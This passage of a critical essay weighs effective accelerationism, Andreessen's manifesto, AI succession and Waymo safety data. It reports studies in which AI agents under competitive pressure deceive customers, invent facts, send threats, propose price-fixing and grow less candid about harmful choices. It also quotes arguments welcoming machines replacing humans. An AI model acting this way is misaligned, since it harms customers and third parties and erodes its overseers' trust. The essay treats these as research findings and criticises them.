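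According to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, most mathematical population geneticists accept the theorem but think nobody has yet found its biological significance. Gardner values it more highly because it isolates the process that makes organisms look designed. But he thinks organisms look designed to maximise their own fitness, not the good of their species. If he is right, the theorem is awkward for e/acc to rely on, because it helps explain how competition can produce excellent competitors while leaving the population worse off.

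Reproductive fitness is also different from welfare. The influenza virus, for example, reproduces successfully but makes people ill. Markets are better than natural selection at promoting welfare, because a firm usually has to offer customers something they want. This is a good reason to like markets, but it comes from economics, not from Fisher.

### Dispersed knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a stronger case for markets in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs exists only in pieces, scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people who use tin start to economise, though most have never heard of the mine. A planner would have to find out how easily each of them could switch to something else, which many don't know themselves until the higher price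 makes them try.

Verdon makes a similar point in a December 2023 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). If all 10,000 employees of a company reported to one chief executive, he says, even an AI chief executive would struggle to absorb all the information and act on it. Companies work better when the people close to a task control it day to day and managers check in less often. This is a plausible argument against the hope that a clever enough machine could plan the whole economy.

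But Hayek's argument works better against detailed plans than against general rules. An official would need to know what a baker knows about her customers to tell her how many loaves to bake, but not to forbid her to bulk out the flour with chalk. Hayek accepted rules of this kind. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he allowed that the state may prohibit certain poisonous substances and limit working hours, and he recognised that prices don't reflect the harm done by factory smoke.

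Verdon's appeal to chaos also weakens his own side's case. He told Fridman that he has no estimate of the probability that AI will kill everyone, because society is too chaotic for anyone to calculate one. If that is true, he can't know that the probability is low either.

### Costs that fall on other people

From the 1920s, oil companies added lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Drivers got what they paid for, but the lead also harmed the brains of children, including those whose parents had no car. Competition between oil companies did little to help these children because they weren't the customers. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol.

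Verdon and Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, discussed it in a debate of about three hours in February 2024. The chapter list in Metacast's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) shows that they began with whether to ban any technology at all and turned to leaded petrol about 15 minutes later.

Verdon's answer to the general problem, as he told Fridman, is to make whoever deploys an AI system liable for what it does. He expects that customers will then avoid unreliable AI, independent auditors will appear because customers want proof of safety, and companies will spend whatever safety requires. He prefers this to a fixed rule, such as the proposal that companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

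Liability makes companies pay for harm they would otherwise ignore, and it lets them find their own ways to prevent it. However, a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 billion can make $50 million from a product that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million, and selling the product is profitable on average. A government could require it to buy insurance against the full damage, but that would be a regulation. Liability also works badly when victims can't trace the harm to its source, and it fails if nobody is left to sue.

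### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Trial and error only works if somebody survives the errors. If a hundred villages each try a different crop and five fail, the others can send them food and avoid planting those crops. Selection works well here because there are many villages. There is only one human civilisation, so if it makes a fatal mistake, nobody will be left to learn from it.

Leahy pressed this point in the debate by saying that the world is not "ergodic". In an ergodic process, the average over many separate trials matches what happens to a single participant over a long time. If a civilisation keeps adopting technologies that each have a 90% chance of doubling its wealth and a 10% chance of destroying the civilisation, its expected wealth grows by 80% each time. After twenty technologies, its expected wealth is about 127,000 times what it was at the start, but it has only a 12%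 chance of still existing.

A commenter under *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Leahy from a machine transcript. Leahy thinks a civilisation that simply accelerates will eventually build something too powerful to handle. It might last a hundred years or a thousand, but there will be an accident. He says AI is only the most pressing example, and that he would have worried about nuclear weapons if he had been born fifty years earlier. The commenter compares this to Nick Bostrom's image of humanity drawing marbles from an urn, one of which may be black and kill everybody.

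The post's author replies that Leahy assumed what he needed to prove, since everyone agrees that we shouldn't build a machine that will kill us all and the disagreement is about whether AI is one. The author expects AI to improve gradually, which would leave plenty of time to stop if necessary. Another commenter points out that nobody has drawn a black marble yet.

These are fair replies, but our survival so far is weak evidence about small risks. If humanity had already adopted thirty powerful technologies, each with a 2% chance of destroying it, we would still have had a 55% chance of being here. With a 10% chance each time, we would have had only a 4% chance, so we can be fairly confident that the risks were not that large. Leahy, however, overstates the risk when he calls disaster guaranteed. It is guaranteed only if the danger doesn't shrink fast enough as civilisation matures.

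The plan to stop later also conflicts with the case against central control. To stop in time, people would have to notice the danger and agree it was real, and somebody would need the power to make every laboratory comply. If regulators are as incompetent as the notes suggest, they probably won't manage this at short notice.

### Would competing AIs keep one another in line?

Verdon expects competition to make AI safe in two ways. Customers will choose AIs that do what they want, much as people turned wolves into dogs. And if many people have AIs of similar ability, none can dominate the rest. He calls this an "adversarial equilibrium" and wants freely available models to stay close behind those of the leading companies.

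The comparison with dogs is only partly reassuring, because buyers select for what they can see and care about. Breeders produced loyal and gentle dogs, but buyers also liked flat faces, so breeders produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

A balance of power can restrain an AI that is trying to take over if its rivals are willing to resist it and are roughly as capable. Such a balance helps less when attacking is much easier than defending. If a hundred groups each have an AI that could help start a pandemic, and each group has a 1% chance of misusing it, the chance that none of them does is only 37%.

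Researchers have begun to test what competition does to AI models, though at much lower stakes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. (Moloch is a nickname for destructive competition, after an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.) The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people, who compared two versions of each message and chose one. One method trained the models on the winning messages. A second method also trained them to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

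After training, both models usually won more often against their untrained versions. With the second method, Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of the time, and so did its product descriptions when El and Zou showed them to real people, who preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons. But GPT-4o, which checked the messages for misconduct, usually found more of it. These are the percentages of messages it flagged before and after training by the second method:

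| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but one trained model made up a silicone case for a watch, and another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

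The rises are real but mostly small. El and Zou's summary reports a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, which is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60%. Llama also became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, so competition and honesty didn't always conflict. When El and Zou described the simulated people using age, income and other demographic facts instead of short biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18% and 19% on average. Campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

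A supporter of markets could also object that these customers never found out the case wasn't silicone. Real customers return goods and write bad reviews. Later experiments lasted longer, and the models could lose more in them.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 simulations in which AI models, usually four at a time, ran rival vending-machine businesses for a year. Thirteen models took part. Their instructions were to run the business profitably and did not encourage or forbid dishonesty. Of the 2,583 emails the models sent one another, 12.6% contained false claims (the most common offence), manipulation, threats or attempts to collude. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to join it in charging $2.50 for standard items. The odds that a model would send an email of any of these kinds were 1.65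 times as high if it had just received one, and 1.58 times as high if its stock was low.

This counts against the idea that rivals will restrain one another, because dishonesty tended to provoke more dishonesty, and some rivals tried to fix prices at customers' expense. However, Li and colleagues found no evidence that more capable models took special advantage of weaker ones, which is more favorable to Verdon's argument.

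*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026) tested ten models as investors who earned points by choosing internet memes to post, some of which were hateful, false or violent. When the models' survival in the game depended on reaching a target, they chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. It also became less candid, mentioning the harm in 43% of its harmful choices, down from 100% without the pressure.

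The harmful choices often brought no advantage. Moderators removed some of the memes, and returns fell under pressure for six of the ten models. In tournaments, the more ethical agents finished higher overall. Verdon could reasonably say that the market rewarded good behaviour, as he predicted. But the other agents did not learn from this and kept choosing harmful memes at high rates after moderators had removed one. Selection might have worked if their owners could have replaced them with better-behaved agents, but only after the harm was done and only because someone was moderating.

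Other work also suggests that honest markets need some deliberate design. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), most models failed to regulate themselves. Some cut prices until the market crashed, and in another market a single deceptive seller posed as many sellers. Further training on market behaviour corrected this. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) examines penalties that a marketplace operator could impose. The operator needn't be a government, and Verdon and bayeslord could welcome competition between marketplaces with different rules. They already like the idea of "network states", communities with different systems of government that compete for members and capital. But this kind of competition relies on people being able to leave a badly run marketplace, and they can't escape a pandemic by moving elsewhere.

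We can't tell from these experiments whether several superintelligent AIs would hold one another in check, but the results count against the assumption that competition alone makes AI trustworthy.

### The danger of monopoly

Supporters of e/acc reply that the alternative is worse. Verdon told Fridman that one of the biggest existential risks is that a small group of companies and officials will jointly control AI and use it to rule everyone else. He calls this "the darkest timeline" and considers it much more likely than a rogue machine, because many people in history have done terrible things once they had enough power. Vitalik Buterin, who disagrees with e/acc about much else, also fears concentrated power.

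Regulation could concentrate the AI industry in a few large companies, because they can influence the rules and afford the lawyers needed to follow them, while a start-up may be able to do neither. Verdon also points to the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when a few board members dismissed the chief executive and nearly brought the company down. He thinks a government or a criminal could easily capture an AI industry with only one or two leading companies.

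This is a good reason to be wary of badly designed regulation, and especially of a single world authority with exclusive control over AI. But free competition can also end in monopoly. Verdon himself worries that Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, that TSMC in Taiwan is their main manufacturer, and that TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. These companies reached their positions largely by beating competitors, not because a regulator planned it.

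The fear of monopoly is also a reason to want many AI developers, which is different from wanting developers to move fast. Suppose twenty laboratories each have to test a new model for six months before releasing it, and the government pays for the tests so that small laboratories can afford them. Progress would be slower than with a single unregulated company, but power would be much less concentrated.

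## Whether it matters if machines replace humans

Most people who fear losing control of AI assume that it would be a disaster if machines took our place. Verdon and bayeslord do not. They write in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which means that they don't mind whether a mind runs on brain cells or on computer chips. Their reasons are these:

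1. Intelligence and consciousness are what matter, and the universe should contain more of both.
2. Machines can have them, and they can spread to the stars only in machines.
3. To insist on the human form is a mistake like placing the Earth at the centre of the universe.
4. If earlier species had feared and blocked their own successors, humans would never have existed.

They conclude that engineers should work directly on moving intelligence out of biology. An e/acc website went further with the statement that "we have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure", which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024).

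The comparison with astronomy is weak because Copernicus corrected a belief about where the Earth is, which gave nobody a reason to care less about what happens to it. Verdon made a milder version of the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that human intelligence is one point in a very large space of possible intelligences, and that exploring the rest could greatly benefit "our wellbeing". He is probably right, but this is a reason to build unusual machines for people's sake rather than to replace them.

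The point about earlier species doesn't show that they would have been wrong to resist. Many people exist only because a war brought their grandparents together, and they can be glad to be alive without approving of the war. A new species can also exist alongside the one it branched from, as polar bears do with brown bears, so we can welcome a new kind of mind without welcoming our own disappearance.

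### Merging, coexistence and replacement

People who call AI our successor may mean that humans will merge with machines, live beside them, or be replaced by them. Verdon told Fridman that humans will most likely augment themselves with AI, that other AI will have no connection with biology, and that "both will coexist". Fridman raised AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Verdon replied that humans plus AI are a powerful combination and that pure AI would not clearly beat it. But he also said that whatever arrangement of matter grows fastest will prevail, and his principles would give him no reason to object if that arrangement contained no people.

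Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI through rewards), goes further. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession to AI or augmented humans is inevitable, for four reasons. Nobody runs the world with a unified view of where it should go. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. They won't stop at human-level intelligence. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

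This prediction leaves room for merging, but Sutton has also accepted replacement. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes him in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". In *The future of AI*, Sutton recommends meeting succession with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that when an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, he replied that he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA".

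Patel accepted all four of Sutton's reasons and still wanted to steer the outcome. He said a Russian in the 1900s could agree that the tsar was governing badly and still want to know what kind of change a revolutionary had in mind. Sutton himself allows that succession could go well or badly. If so, its inevitability is a reason to try to make it go well, but not a reason to hurry.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected all three outcomes, roughly in sequence. The Futurist (1999) describes his forecast that humanity would begin a long, comfortable retirement as early as 2050, while robots did the work. Later we might have the status of animals in a nature preserve, or of pets. Many people would upload themselves into computers and become "ex humans", according to Blackwell's synopsis of his book *Robot*. He expected the human race to end up "usurped by its own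 artificial progeny", according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*. This didn't trouble him, because he thought the machines would share our values and be the children of our minds.

Daniel Faggella interviewed Sutton for The Trajectory's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* and runs a series about what would make a "worthy successor" to humanity. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) says Faggella believes humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once believed that humans are a stepping stone to machine life but now rejects the idea.

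Many supporters of e/acc do not want machines to replace humans. Verdon and bayeslord attribute post-humanism only to "parts of e/acc", including Verdon himself. Andreessen, as Lovely describes him in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, expects AI to bring a golden age of "radical abundance", and the purpose of building it is to benefit people.

However, merging and coexistence may not last. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that superior beings would have no reason to keep humans who were useless to them and used up resources. This conclusion is hasty, since rich countries support millions of retired people who produce nothing. But retired people can vote and have children who love them, and humans would need equally reliable protection.

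Alexander doubts that merging with AI would keep us competitive. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. Chess is only one game, but this is evidence against Verdon's hope for human-AI combinations.

### Would unconscious machines lose out?

Even someone with no attachment to human beings might regret a universe full of intelligent machines that feel nothing. Verdon and bayeslord reply that no one needs to worry about such "zombies", because they would be at an evolutionary disadvantage compared with conscious minds.

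Whether this is true depends on whether consciousness affects behaviour. Philosophers usually define a zombie as something that behaves exactly like a conscious being but has no experiences. Selection acts on behaviour, so it would not favour one over the other. If consciousness does affect behaviour, it will spread only where it is the most efficient way to get useful behaviour. It may have been the most efficient way for animals with brains, but machines may not need it, just as aircraft fly faster than birds without feathers or flapping wings.

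If consciousness comes automatically with enough intelligence, as the notes propose, highly intelligent zombies cannot exist, so evolution would have none to eliminate. If it doesn't, the claim that evolution would eliminate them needs its own evidence, and Verdon and bayeslord give none. Their thermodynamics may even imply the opposite, because a machine that did the same work without spending energy on experience would have more left for growth.

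### Bostrom's uninhabited society

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers what selection might do to minds once they can run as software. He calls it "Panglossian" to trust evolution in future because of its past successes, after Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who believes that all is for the best. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, any observers would live on the remaining planets and would look back on an unbroken run of success, even though life usually failed.

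In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people upload their minds by scanning their brains and running them on computers. To save effort, an upload rents a specialised module to do its arithmetic, then another for language, and finally one to make its decisions. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves are outcompeted by more efficient rivals. The result may be what Bostrom calls an "uninhabited society", made up of large, complex organisations of modules with great wealth but nobody conscious to enjoy it. In a second scenario, minds remain conscious, but selection favours those who do nothing except work, and friendship, music and jokes disappear.

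Bostrom argues that these pleasures could vanish, even though they have survived evolution so far, because our present comfort depends on unusual conditions. The economy has grown faster than the population, raising average income, because humans reproduce slowly and many want few children. But software can copy itself at once. If an upload and all its copies doubled in number every week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion of them after a year. No economy could grow that fast, and average income would fall until it barely covered the cost of running a mind. An upload that spent its time on music might then be unable to pay for its electricity.

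Bostrom is not reassured by the possibility that play and art would survive as ways of showing off, like the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Peacocks display to attract mates, which uploads don't need, and an auditor could inspect an upload's abilities directly, so the upload wouldn't have to show them off.

Conscious minds could also survive but hold a shrinking share of resources. Suppose they begin with half of all resources, and their holdings grow by 4% a year while those of unconscious rivals grow by 5%. Their share falls to about 28% after a century and to less than 1% after five centuries. Bostrom calls such an outcome a "disaster". That sounds too strong, since conscious minds would be far richer than when they started, but matter and energy are finite, and whatever the rivals had taken would no longer be available for anyone to enjoy.

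A society could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds, but rival societies without the tax would outgrow it. Bostrom therefore thinks that if evolution is heading towards a terrible outcome, only a "singleton" could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government, a stable alliance or perhaps even a shared moral code that enforces itself. He admits that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent, which is the outcome Verdon fears most.

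Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that no single agent or system of values could stay coherent enough to define the whole future. If that is correct, we have less reason to fear a permanent tyranny, but we also lose the only remedy Bostrom could find and have to live with whatever selection favours. Bostrom claims only that we have no strong reason to think his scenarios likely or unlikely. That uncertainty is enough to undermine the notes, because Verdon and bayeslord rely on the process going well by itself.

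### The charge of bias

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. (In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", as Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports. A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer.)

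Page's accusation is partly right. If a machine can suffer, we shouldn't ignore its suffering because it runs on silicon, and Bostrom agrees that the material makes no fundamental moral difference. But this doesn't mean that machines may replace us, just as believing that my neighbour's children matter as much as mine doesn't mean that someone may swap them.

Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious, have hopes and dreams, and are more advanced than we are. He bets that even Page would want to fight them, because people have rights to life, liberty and property that they don't lose when more intelligent beings arrive.

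Defenders of succession can reply that nobody has to be killed. Over several centuries, people might choose to upload themselves or have fewer children, and machines might inherit the Earth without wronging anyone. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, not "imposed on people". This is a good answer, but it is hard to combine with a demand for maximum speed, because billions of people would need time to understand what they were agreeing to, and many would refuse. Sutton also warns against "entitlement", the feeling that we were here first and should always have things our way, but wanting to keep living in one's own home is a much smaller demand than wanting to control the universe.

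Attachment to humanity may also be a good reason to oppose being replaced by machines. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought the question left for a human being was which side she was on. A racist could ask the same question, but most people recognise that loyalty has limits. A father may save his own daughter from a fire first, but he may not push another child into it to make room for her. Similarly, loyalty to humanity wouldn't excuse cruelty to conscious machines that already exist, but it may allow us not to build a species that would replace us, since machines that are never built can't be wronged.

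*The Memetics of AI Successionism* directs the charge of bias at people who welcome succession instead. It points out that the thought of extinction is painful, which gives people a motive to redescribe it as good news, and that people like to be on the winning side of history. These motives may explain why some people welcome succession, but they can't show that those people are wrong, just as Page's accusation can't show that Musk is wrong.

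A harder problem is that nobody can yet verify that a machine is conscious. We attribute feelings to other people partly because they have brains like ours. A language model has no such brain, and because it learned from human writing, it can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. A defender of succession may answer that we can't strictly prove that other people are conscious either, and that too much doubt could lead us to enslave beings who suffer. This is a reason to treat machines with care, but it doesn't justify handing the world over to them, because we could not take it back if they turned out to feel nothing.

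### If only human welfare counts

The case for speed depends heavily on how much a world of machines would be worth. Suppose that civilisation is worth 100 without superintelligence and 130 with it if things go well, and that *p* is the probability that the machines replace us. The expected value of building it is:

(1 − *p*) × 130 + *p* × *M*

*M* is the value of a world that contains only machines. If only human welfare counts, *M* is zero, and building superintelligence is worthwhile only if *p* is below about 23%. If *M* is 100, building it is never worse than holding back, however likely the machines are to replace us. The figures are invented, but they show how much Verdon's lack of allegiance to biology helps his case, because it removes most of the reason to fear the worst outcome.

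It also removes most of the reason to hurry. If a machine civilisation would last a billion years, spending a thousand years on making sure it was conscious and decent would take up a millionth of its lifespan. A delay of even ten years matters far more to a man whose illness will kill him in five. Verdon seems to recognise this, because when Fridman pressed him, he appealed to our "self-interest" and to our responsibility to "future humans". Those are better reasons for speed than the spread of intelligence. But the people who most need rapid progress would also be among those the machines displaced.

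## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto: slowing AI as killing

Many people want faster AI for the sake of humans, not entropy or machine minds. Andreessen (2023) gives the best-known argument of this kind in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He holds that everything good depends on economic growth, which can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich societies are losing population and natural resources are limited, he argues, technology is the only lasting source of growth. He considers AI especially valuable because it can help with almost any problem. He infers that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented, had it not been held back, are "a form of murder".

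The essay consists mostly of short statements of belief. Readers who want evidence have to find it elsewhere, though a good deal exists. Instead of notes, Andreessen lists more than fifty "patron saints" whose work readers can look up, including Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answered listeners' questions about the essay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, an episode of their firm's podcast that re-aired in January 2026.

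### Growth and technology

Economists usually add a source of growth that Andreessen leaves out, which is capital: machines, buildings and roads. A common textbook model relates output per worker, *y*, to capital per worker, *k*, and the level of technology, *A*:

*y* = *A* × *k*<sup>1/3</sup>

If a country doubles its machines per worker, output per worker rises by about 26%. To gain another 26%, it must double them again, which takes twice as many new machines. The more machines it has, the more wear out, and eventually the country spends all its savings on replacements and stops growing. *A* can keep rising in the model, so Andreessen is right that lasting growth in output per person has to come from technology. Robert Solow, who developed this kind of model, estimated in 1957 that technical change accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909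 and 1949.

The world's population still grows by about 70 million people a year, though the United Nations expects it to peak in the 2080s, so Andreessen is wrong to suggest that it may already be shrinking. He also says that more people produce more ideas. If so, technological progress may slow when the population falls. This strengthens his case for AI, since machines that can do research could make up for a shortage of researchers.

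### Whether growth improves lives

Global life expectancy at birth rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 today. According to the World Bank, the share of people living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for prices, fell from more than 40% in 1990 to about 10% in 2025. Much of that fall took place in China after the government let farmers and firms sell for profit, as Andreessen would predict.

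But higher incomes explain only part of the gain in health. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries' incomes and life expectancies in the 1930s and the 1960s. People in the 1960s lived much longer than people in the 1930s at the same income. He attributed only 10% to 25% of the worldwide gain in life expectancy to rising incomes. Most of the rest came from advances such as vaccines and antibiotics, which poor countries could use without first becoming rich. A mixture of sugar, salt and water, which costs a few cents, has saved tens of millions of children from dying of diarrhoea. Costa Ricans live about two years longer than Americans on roughly a third of the income.

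Andreessen's statement that "everything good is downstream of growth" is too strong, because Preston's result is stronger evidence for the value of technology than of growth, and Andreessen treats the two as nearly the same. A government that accepted the evidence might spend more on medical research without caring much about the size of the economy.

Whether growth makes people happier is more controversial. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had become no happier since 1946, although their incomes had risen a great deal. He suggested that people judge their income by comparing it with other people's. If so, raising everyone's income in a rich country would not make people happier overall.

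Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged Easterlin in 2008 with surveys from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and that satisfaction rose roughly with the logarithm of income, without stopping at any income level. Easterlin and his colleagues replied that a boom can make people happier for a few years, but that over ten years or more, faster-growing countries did not gain more happiness.

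In 2025 Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik suggested that people may change what they mean by a number when they rate their lives. A woman who rated her life 7 out of 10 in 1955 and her granddaughter who gives the same answer today may have very different lives in mind. Prati and Senik used old surveys in which Americans had also rated their own past, and estimated that wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on people accurately remembering how they used to feel, and the dispute continues.

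Both sides can accept that money matters most to people who have little. If satisfaction follows the logarithm of income, an extra $1,000 a year does about 35 times as much for someone living on $1,000 as for someone living on $50,000. The evidence that growth has been good is strongest for the poor, and it comes from growth at the speeds that actually occurred. (Tyler Cowen's case for faster growth rests on how small differences compound over generations.)

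### Who receives the gains

Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus to show that innovation benefits everyone. Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business had kept about 2% of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. Andreessen says the other 98% goes to society, which makes innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

Nordhaus inferred the figure from how much profits rose when productivity did. It is an average for one country over half a century. He did not subtract harm to bystanders, such as the children poisoned by leaded petrol, or measure how the other 98% was divided within society. Even an equal split would leave large gaps. If a hundred founders and investors shared 2% of an invention worth $1 trillion, and the world's eight billion people shared the rest, each founder or investor would receive $200 million and everybody else about $122.

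The estimate also implies, though Andreessen does not say so, that markets left alone will produce less innovation than people need, because inventors who keep so little of the value they create have too little reason to invent. Economists usually treat this as an argument for governments to pay for research.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June essay on the website of his firm, a16z, Andreessen (2023) also answers the fear that the owners of AI will take everything. He argues that owners make the most money by selling to as many customers as possible, so prices fall until everyone can afford the product, as happened with radios and mobile phones. He blames inequality on housing, education and health care, where he thinks governments keep new technology out.

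This account fits phones well, but most people pay for their phones out of wages, and AI may reduce what employers will pay them. Andreessen replies in the manifesto that technology raises wages and that comparative advantage guarantees high employment whatever machines can do. Comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with others, doesn't guarantee that the weaker partner will earn enough to live on. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do some jobs, but their work was no longer worth the price of their hay. Ricardo, whom Andreessen names as a patron saint, added a chapter to his *Principles* in 1821 admitting that machinery could harm workers.

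Wages have usually caught up, but slowly. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. A weaver who was twenty in 1790 probably didn't live to see the improvement. Andreessen asks us to care about people who will die before a delayed technology arrives, and by the same reasoning we should care about people who lose their livelihoods when it arrives quickly. Pensions, retraining and a share of the profits could help them. Andreessen accepts that growth can pay for a welfare system, but he rejects a universal basic income.

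Andreessen also belongs to the group that receives the founders' and investors' share. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, points out that his firm was one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it turned to AI. In the June essay, Andreessen raises a similar suspicion about his opponents, dividing supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who believe in it sincerely, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from it. The names come from the prohibition of alcohol in the United States, which devout Christians supported on principle and illegal sellers grew rich from. He says that people who receive a salary or grants to spread alarm about AI are probably Bootleggers. By the same test, Andreessen is a Bootlegger for the other side, since he ends the essay by saying that he and his firm are thrilled to back as many AI engineers as they can.

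A venture capitalist like Marc Andreessen can lose only what he invests in a company but may make a hundred times as much, so he can profit from gambles that are bad for everybody else. This doesn't refute his argument, but it gives us a reason to check his unsourced claims.

### Driverless cars

Andreessen's list of deaths that AI could prevent begins with car crashes. Driverless cars are a good test of his claim because they have already driven long distances on public roads.

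Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo puts the difference at 841 injury crashes (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*), which implies that human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo had about 185.

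Researchers outside the company found a smaller but still large advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

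The figure of 841 depends on the assumption that a human would otherwise have driven every mile. Some passengers would have taken the train or stayed at home, and taxis drive some miles empty. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software, so its past record may not reflect how safe its cars are now. Deaths are also much rarer than injuries. At the American rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over Waymo's whole record, too few for a reliable comparison. Still, Waymo's cars cause so few serious injuries that they very probably save lives.

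Waymo's cars have done less well on freeways. On 5 November 2026 three of them drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. In San Francisco another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and the company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. It had also paused them after similar incidents in May, then made changes and gradually resumed from late July. Waymo says the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The restrictions will stay until Waymo can show regulators that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

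If slowing AI is a form of murder, California's officials may be guilty of it for restricting Waymo's freeway trips. Their decision was still reasonable, even if it turns out to have led to someone's death, because an attempted repair had failed to fix a fault and freeways were the part of the service with the least evidence. Waymo had offered passengers freeway trips in California for only a year, so most of its good record probably comes from other roads. The officials did not restrict its service on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

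A ban on all driverless cars would be much harder to defend. At the rates Waymo reports, every 100 million miles that people drove themselves instead would result in roughly 310 more injury crashes. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared allowing driverless cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. They found that waiting could lead to hundreds of thousands more American deaths over several decades, partly because driverless cars improve with use. Reimer thinks robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. He may be right about what the public will accept, but a regulator who insisted on that standard would let people die in crashes that driverless cars could have prevented.

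### Killing and failing to save

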